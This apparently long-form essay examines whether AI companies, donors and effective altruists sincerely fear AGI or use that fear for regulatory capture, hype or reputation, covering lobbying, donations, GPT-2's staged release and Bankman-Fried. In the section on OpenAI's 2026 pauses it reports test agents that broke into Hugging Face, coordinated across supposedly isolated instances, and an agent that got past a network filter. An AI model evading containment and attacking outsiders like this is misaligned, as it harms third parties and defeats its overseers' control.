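| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Did not endorse; its trade associations opposed it | Asked for it | Hassabis backed Amodei's call |
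| Meta | Promoted open models; LeCun dismissed the danger | Opposed | Did not endorse; called it a step towards balanced regulation | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Zuckerberg lobbied against an executive order |

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were asking senators to pass the ban. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks as key figures in persuading Trump not to sign the order in May 2026.

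Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023 fits the charge best. He asked Congress to exempt small companies and open-source projects, but a licence for advanced models would still have been a barrier to any start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI. However, he did not keep pursuing the proposal. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had privately asked the European Union not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Congress never passed a licensing law.

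Anthropic's support for SB 53 also fits the charge of regulatory capture to some extent. The company already published a safety policy, so the law required little new work from it, while a large rival without a policy would have to write one. Amodei's argument about the exemption counters the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but not the charge that it wanted to inconvenience Meta or xAI. But a company that believes in publishing safety policies would also publish its own and then ask for a law, so we can't tell from Anthropic's support for SB 53 which motive came first.

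SB 1047 is much harder to reconcile with capture. The Center for AI Safety, whose largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, had a political arm that co-sponsored the bill, so the bill clearly had the support of Yandle's Baptists. But three of the four companies that were supposed to benefit as the bootleggers opposed it. The fourth, Anthropic, asked for changes that weakened the bill and then gave it lukewarm support.

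The companies lobbied much more consistently for pre-emption. Replacing 50 sets of state rules with one good national law would be a legitimate aim, but the 2025 ban would have blocked the state rules without replacing them. An industry that persuades a government not to regulate it has also shaped policy to serve its own interests. By this measure Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, was a better example of corporate influence than Anthropic, which opposed the ban.

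Amodei's 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown needs closer scrutiny. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together and newcomers had to follow the same limits, the leaders might keep their positions without earning them. But they might lose their lead if the limits applied only to the most powerful models and others caught up. The outcome would depend on the details, which the companies would have a strong interest in writing.

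### Donations and the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who want such laws. Each group is a super PAC or funds them. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on advertising but must not coordinate with the candidates they help.

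Individual employees can give up to $3,500 directly to a candidate for each election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) analysed federal filings up to the end of March and found that Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI's had made 162 worth more than $300,000. About 70 Anthropic employees gave an average of $12,500 each. Some staff at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main donor, gave to the same candidates.

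Anthropic's employees had given $186,000 to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and more than $110,000 to Wiener, who was also running for Congress. These gifts were small next to the $25 million that AI super PACs had spent on races by late May, but a campaign can use them for whatever it needs.

The Anthropic donations are weak evidence of motive, because laws that Anthropic's staff believe in may also help their company. Donations by OpenAI's staff are more informative. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the top donors among them gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted him to lose. These employees were funding a candidate whose laws would bind their own employer. That looks more like conviction than an attempt at capture, though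 it isn't evidence about the companies' own lobbying.

Leading the Future was also the bigger spender at the start, with about five times what Anthropic had put into Public First. If political spending shaped AI policy in 2026, opponents of regulation were at least as able to use it as supporters were.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over whether the company could limit how the armed forces used its models. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then accused Anthropic of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The dispute is evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company whose main aim was to capture its regulator would be unlikely to choose this fight.

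The campaign against the movement itself started in September, after Amodei and others called for a slowdown. The Pentagon posted its slogan about Americanism, and its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that EA's push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

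The following week, a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". The memo also mentioned veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without connecting Amodei to any of them, and called his family's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot".

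The memo describes Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. He was an early donor and a friend of several founders, but he did not start any of its main organisations. The memo is right about some other things, including his sister's marriage to Karnofsky. Anthropic plays down these links, and Amanda Askell has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

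Sacks's two accusations are in tension, because Anthropic's leaders could spread fear to capture regulators without believing their own warnings, whereas members of a doomsday cult would believe them. Yandle's model includes both sincere and self-interested advocates, but usually in different organisations. People can also come to believe sincerely in whatever makes them rich, which is perhaps the most plausible version of the charge and the hardest to test.

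Peter Singer answered the campaign in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, where he writes that he first thought the Pentagon's post was satire. He points out that GiveWell's recommended charities have received more than $2.6 billion, which GiveWell estimates will save over 340,000 lives. This is a fair reply to the claim that the movement doesn't care about living people, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about AI.

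The attacks did not obviously persuade the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw an opportunity in the attention, saying that "people are curious to learn about us now" (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The movement also has critics outside Trump's circle. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

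### "Pacing the Frontier" and the claim of a plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face became public, about 1,300 employees of American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to slow the development of AI that automates AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

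The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, described the letter as one step in a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. According to the newspaper, the other steps were bills in Congress, an investigation of the attack, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and finally Amodei's essay of 12 September.

| Step | Evidence that the Review offers | What the evidence supports |
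|---|---|---|
| Bills, 23 July | Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte acted within two days, and Anthropic ranks high among their campaign contributors | Interest in AI and a quick reaction. Companies may not give to candidates, so the money came from employees or a company committee. |
| Letter, 28 July | Guidelight's leaders and Encode's donors have ties to effective altruism | Shared funding and acquaintances. Both Guidelight leaders had also worked at OpenAI, which the Review does not mention. |
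| Investigation, 26 August | Staff at METR and Redwood Research have worked for, married or dated effective altruists | The investigators belong to the same community. OpenAI itself brought Redwood in. |
| Coxon's resignation, September | The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before his first post, and allies shared the post within 15 minutes | Someone planned the announcement |
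| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours | Possibly that they had seen it beforehand |

Some of the links the Review draws are weaker than they look. It several times cites a person's EA Forum account, which shows only that the person once registered on the website. Lieu introduced a bill on AI and nuclear weapons in April 2023, so his interest predates the 2026 donation. The Review also describes Jaan Tallinn as leading the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark. Steven Adler of Guidelight previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, an unlikely background for someone in a plot to slow it down.

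The funding links are mostly real, but they are poor evidence of a plan. Since a few donors have paid for most independent work on AI safety, almost any public event on the subject will involve people they have funded. Suppose such ties would appear 95 percent of the time if there were a plan and 90 percent of the time if not. Someone who thought a plan 10 percent likely should then raise that estimate to only about 10.5 percent after finding them.

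Coxon's announcement is the exception, because it was clearly prepared. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet his post got 175 million views, and 27 members of Congress shared it. People who resign in protest often give a newspaper an interview in advance and warn a few friends, so the preparation shows a publicity plan for one day in September. It does not connect Coxon with Amodei, whose company he accused of gambling with people's lives.

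A plan for the whole summer would also have had to either include an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI did not intend, or begin after it. The Review has no message, budget or schedule that links one step to the next. The evidence fits a more ordinary explanation, that groups with the same donors and similar beliefs were already prepared to campaign and used a frightening event as advocates for any cause would. Some of these groups very probably talked to one another, and messages between them might yet show that they did more than talk.

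Peter Thiel, the first large donor to Yudkowsky's institute, co-founded the Review in 1987, and Sacks once edited it. By the method of the Review's own article, these ties would place it in both the network it describes and the campaign against that network.

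## The charges of hype, borrowed reputation and neglect of present harms

A company or donor can benefit from fear of AGI without getting any law passed. Some critics say that an AI company advertises its product when it warns that it could end the world. Others say that donors and founders used the cause of saving humanity to improve their own reputations, or that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. These charges need different evidence, and any of them could be true even if the danger from AGI is real.

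### Warnings as advertising

Critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers can attract investors, though similar warnings would hurt sales of most products, because a machine that could overpower humanity could presumably also do most people's jobs. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, as saying that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it.

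Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics accept a seller's exaggerated claims and turn the promises into threats. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AGI, but Vinsel's complaint was mainly about critics. In 2024, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead of the ones hurting people now.

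In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres by arguing that people are bad at cooperating to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Sellers of earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work. AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever larger models, and that people who warn of extinction strengthen that promise by making flawed systems look all-powerful.

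This objection is strong against the reasoning of OpenAI's founders, who began from the premise that somebody would build AGI anyway, but weak against people who want governments to stop AGI, since they deny that it is inevitable. AI Now mostly treats the two groups alike.

Its argument also depends on how capable the systems are. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as narrow. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The test is still narrow because its questions have definite answers, but the higher score makes it harder to call the models shallow.

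Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy, arguing that the concept is too vague to refute, the predicted date keeps moving, and believers feel they have seen a hidden truth. The concept is vague, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft showed, but some forecasters have committed to dates. In 2011, Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by about 2028. When Ajeya Cotra revised her date in 2022, she moved it ten years closer, whereas people protecting a failed prophecy usually postpone it.

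Warning of extinction would be a poor way for companies to win over the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. Investors and recruits may respond differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that, since 2022, investment may have led to worry about AI rather than the reverse. On this account, ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made others worry about it.

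### The model that was too dangerous to release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and published a much smaller one as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

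Many machine learning researchers were angry. Packt Hub collected some of their posts, including one by Anima Anandkumar, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making its work harder to reproduce. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for the company, saying it had done good work, exaggerated it by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who saw the decision as a publicity stunt.

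People in AI policy mostly approved. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* welcomed the debate but conceded that GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. CSET had received its $55 million from Open Philanthropy the month before, and Karnofsky was then on OpenAI's board.

Some evidence supports the hype theory. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, so it clearly wanted them to write about it. OpenAI also needed money. It created its for-profit arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

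The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton made a more technical objection in a blog post carried by Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was sound but ordinary research that dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. If so, withholding it would achieve nothing. One reader replied that OpenAI had expected others to copy the model and only wanted to buy time for a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start one. But he also thought both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's researchers could have been sincerely alarmed by the fake news articles their model wrote.

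The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, arguing that Photoshop did little lasting damage because people learned to distrust photographs, and that the public should likewise encounter the new technology early. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputed that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. It cited a test in which a model needs the whole passage to predict its last word. GPT-2's perplexity on this test was 8.6, meaning it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. By OpenAI's account, the previous best was 99.

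OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but that those people understood little about machine learning and had apparently built nothing dangerous. The report attributes this discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have given some would-be abusers the idea.

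They also admitted that well-funded groups such as governments were hard to observe, and that secrecy no longer worked because others could build the model themselves. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his own copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to its staff and others.

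A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to report that it had found almost no misuse of a model that had caused alarm. Several contributors to the report also cared about AI risk for its own sake, including Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who both later joined Anthropic. On the other hand, OpenAI gave up very little by its decision, since it was not selling GPT-2 and its largest sacrifice was to publish a research model nine months late. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that evidence of misuse might change its plans, but it found almost none, so nobody learned whether it would have withheld the model for longer.

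A year later, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service and kept the model private. Because a company could now make money by keeping a model private, outsiders could no longer treat doing so as a sign of caution. GPT-2 is therefore an ambiguous case, since real concern and good publicity were both reasons to withhold it.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 were more expensive. In July, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had taken part. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

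OpenAI soon paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and tool use by its most capable models. A week later, according to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

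This is an odd way to advertise. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will not be reassured to hear that the supplier's agents attack other companies. OpenAI also lost time to its competitors, and Anthropic released a new model on 22 September. The incidents are even harder to explain as marketing, because Hugging Face was a real victim and METR was not part of OpenAI.

But the pauses do not prove that OpenAI acted from conscience. A senator had opened an investigation of the attack by mid-September, and a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to look careful. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after putting it in its own highest category of danger for cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face shows that badly contained agents can do serious damage, a much weaker claim than that AGI could cause human extinction. The people who were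 supposed to contain the agents also bear some of the blame for the attack.

### Bankman-Fried's reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he heard about effective altruism from MacAskill. He took a well-paid job at a trading firm so he could give more away, and donated a large part of his salary years before FTX existed. So he probably did not adopt the movement's ideas just to promote the company.

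Effective altruists certainly helped to promote Sam Bankman-Fried's image as an altruist. The image helped his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, because people who deposit money at an unregulated exchange have to trust whoever runs it, and a billionaire who says he intends to give away nearly everything seems to have little reason to steal. FTX's magazine advertisements in 2022 presented him as someone who had gone into cryptocurrency to do good. Effective altruists gained too, from his grants and from a famous example of someone who had followed their advice. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud, and the judge later put FTX customers' losses at $8 billion.

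The awkward question for the movement is whether its ideas contributed to the crime. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent. But the chance that anything survives ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Bankman-Fried was applying the same expected-value reasoning that led effective altruists to focus on AGI, but without any limit on the risk.

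Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and testified against him under a plea agreement, said he had told her that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into his utilitarianism. Her testimony suggests a link between his philosophy and his conduct, but many people with no such philosophy have also misused customers' money.

Days after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and effective altruist. She asked whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed, then added that a lot of it was, but not all. He also said that reputations were, to some extent, made of such talk. He evidently had not expected her to publish the messages, and later claimed that he had meant other kinds of corporate virtue.

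After FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the end justifies the means. Karnofsky had warned in September 2022, two months before the collapse, that a movement devoted to maximising the good was dangerous unless its members had a strong sense of moderation and ordinary decency. These statements show that the movement did not recommend fraud, but they do less to explain why its leaders trusted Sam Bankman-Fried. Time reported in 2023 that several of them had heard complaints about his honesty and management from 2018 onwards.

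Complaints of that kind do not show that anyone knew of a crime. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's organisations, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The failure looks more like the usual reluctance of charities to question a large donor, which is embarrassing for a movement whose members believe they judge evidence unusually well. Effective Ventures returned about $26.8 million to FTX's creditors.

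*Defective Altruism* (2022), a hostile article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that the movement's name shows a desire for moral prestige, since it implies that everyone else is ineffective or selfish. This reads too much into a name that MacAskill thought the public would never see. It is more informative to look at what people do when the association becomes a burden. Since 2022, and especially since the White House began to attack the movement, being associated with it has done little for anyone's reputation. Anthropic's leaders now play down their ties to it, so they are not using its name to look good, although the company still presents itself as unusually responsible.

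### Was poverty relief a front?

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks the problem goes back to the movement's beginnings. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), she argues that it has a public side focused on helping the poor and a core that works on existential risk and pursues transhumanist aims. On her account, causes such as malaria nets attract donors, and the movement then uses their goodwill for something they might not have supported.

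Gleiberman relies heavily on old forum posts and papers. Jason Matheny, who later ran CSET and RAND, introduced Toby Ord to the measures that health economists use to compare charities. By 2006 Matheny was also arguing that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way for donors to save lives. MacAskill listed existential risk as a cause in posts from 2010 onwards, and it was part of the plan for 80,000 Hours from the start. Some of the Oxford founders therefore took existential risk seriously earlier than the usual story of gradual conversion suggests.

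However, they wrote these things on public websites under traceable names. Karnofsky, who directed the movement's largest pool of money, publicly advised donors in 2012 not to give to the Singularity Institute. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given more to global health than to any other cause, whereas they would normally have given it less if it were a front for another cause.

Effective altruists have also tried to correct the impression she describes. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours published a list of misconceptions about the movement in 2020, including that it is only about fighting poverty. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex and is sympathetic to the movement, argued in November 2023 that its work had already saved about 200,000 lives, whatever one thinks of its views on AI.

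The more modest version of Gleiberman's charge is harder to answer. Poverty is easier to explain to a newcomer than 10^16 future people, so organisers had a reason to start with it even when they cared more about AI. A student who joined to fight malaria and found her group mostly discussing AGI could fairly feel misled, even though everything was on the website. Finding out how common this was would require comparing what introductory talks covered with what the speakers were funding and working on, and nobody seems to have done this systematically.

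### Who gets left out

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru led a team on AI ethics at Google until late 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* in Wired. She argued that rich donors had used the movement to steer AI research, and that their money had helped start a race to build harmful systems. She wrote that the same few people funded both AI companies and the research that was supposed to make AI safe, while the communities most likely to suffer had no say.

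The early funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports much of this. But Gebru also claimed that present harms were being neglected, and others have said so more strongly. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argues in *Effective obfuscation* that it is "no coincidence" that talk of AGI leaves little room for discussion of biased algorithms, badly paid data workers and the rights of artists. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

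Some people who worry about extinction say that preventing it should come before other issues. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The paper also notes that most AI companies' safety frameworks set no level of racial discrimination at which the company must act. NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions.

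Its main evidence is a survey of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. Of the safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Some of this follows from the method. The language model that sorted the papers had to put each one in a single category, and its definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racist software would therefore usually count as ethics, which helps explain why no safety paper made race its main subject. The study responds that it took its definition from the institutions that now decide what safety means, which is a reasonable criticism of those institutions.

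The figures also do not show that safety research displaced ethics research. The two ethics conferences that ran throughout the period accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, growing slightly faster than the whole sample. Ethics papers at the larger conferences may have fared worse, but in a field that nearly tripled in size, one subject can overtake another without displacing it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. It asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. The two concerns are logically compatible, but money and politicians' time are limited, so caring about both does not guarantee that both get enough.

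### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published a more ambitious criticism in the same First Monday special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an early group of optimistic transhumanists, singularitarians hope to bring about the singularity, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space and merge with machines.

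In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because it was "unmanageable" to list every movement tied to each person in the paper. Bostrom, for example, has ties to several of the seven. Gebru says she was mainly interested in eugenics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build a superior intelligence comes from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist. Later transhumanists wanted to improve people with technology instead, which Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics. They believe that this second wave kept the older movement's ranking of people by intelligence.

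Members of the movement have given critics some evidence. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Nick Beckstead, who later led the FTX Future Fund, argued in his 2013 dissertation that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive.

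A common objection is that the acronym groups together people who disagree. James Hughes, who runs a transhumanist think tank, and Eli Sennesh compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in 2023 and complained that it ignores left-wing futurists. Ozy Brennan made similar criticisms in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. The problem is visible in Globaia's guide to the seven movements, which lists under rationalism both Yudkowsky, who considers the founding of OpenAI a disaster, and Peter Thiel, who helped fund DeepMind. Grouping them can show that they moved in the same circles, but it cannot explain why Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI.

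The claim of descent has a different weakness, because an idea with a shameful origin can lose its old purpose. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now routinely use to measure discrimination. An argument's origin matters only if the argument still needs the bad assumption. Beckstead's argument does rank lives by where people live, and a critic can attack it directly. Good's argument about machines that design better machines does not require any ranking of people, so its ancestry is no reason to reject it.

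### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge of neglect on ordinary readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

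They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

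The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The figure in brackets is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
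| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If warnings of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. The same headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

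The paper's title slightly overstates these results. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants came from a paid survey website and answered right after reading five headlines, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. People can also rate every risk highly, because rating one higher does not require rating another lower.

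The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence that people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others too. That may be true of readers, but a foundation that spends $1 million on alignment research cannot spend the same money on auditing hiring software, even if its staff care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

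Anyone who says that money was diverted also has to say where it would otherwise have gone. If Karnofsky had never worried about AGI, Open Philanthropy would more likely have spent its AI money on malaria nets, farm animals or pandemics than on research on biased algorithms, which it had never made a priority. The people who lost out may have been poor people abroad, as Dylan Matthews feared in 2015.

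Public money is a better place to look for diversion. Open Philanthropy paid for only a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme on AI safety. The foundation had earlier run a programme of similar size with Amazon on fairness in AI. The foundation's internal records might show whether Open Philanthropy's offer moved public money from one subject to the other. But fear of AI may also have brought in new money for work on present harms. In November 2023, at the height of the debate about extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and democracy.

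### How to judge a motive

Nobody can observe whether a founder or donor is sincere, but it helps to ask whether they held the belief before they stood to gain from it, whether what they say in private matches what they say in public, and what they gave up for it.

| Person | Belief before interest? | Private words | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried | Yes, he gave from his salary before FTX | Told a journalist that ethics was to a large extent a front | Part of his early salary, then largely other people's money |
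| Altman | Yes, he warned of extinction three months before proposing OpenAI | Fear of AGI, mixed with a wish to beat Google and later to discourage rivals | Training time and a planned release in 2026 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Yes, they funded AI safety years before they invested in Anthropic | Few have become public | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and their personal gains from Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, he advised Open Philanthropy on AI years before founding Anthropic | Few have become public | An early release of Claude in 2022, and a pledged 80 percent of his wealth, but not the lead in a race |

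All of them pass the first test, so it does little to distinguish them. It does rule out the crudest form of the hype charge, that they invented the fear to sell a product. But a belief someone formed honestly at 25 can become very hard to give up at 40, when a trillion-dollar company depends on it.

Private messages are better evidence because the writer usually has less reason to perform. The founders' emails show that Altman and Musk feared AGI even in private. But most of the emails became public through a lawsuit in which each side chose the ones that hurt the other. People also perform for their colleagues, especially when trying to recruit them.

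A sacrifice is the strongest evidence of sincerity when it is large relative to what the person has, brings no reward and is hard to reverse. A billionaire's gift meets these conditions less well than it first appears to, because he keeps his standard of living and gains respect. Bankman-Fried's donations looked like a sacrifice until people learned that he was giving away FTX customers' money.

Employees often give up more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI let former employees keep their shares after the terms became public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* observes that such agreements restricted talk of every kind of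 harm, which would be a strange policy for a company that wanted its staff to spread fear of extinction. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, two months before the company went public. Leaving brought him an enormous audience, which allies had helped him prepare for. But he could have waited a few months, reached most of that audience and kept more of the money, so he very probably meant what he said about the danger, though this doesn't show that he was right.
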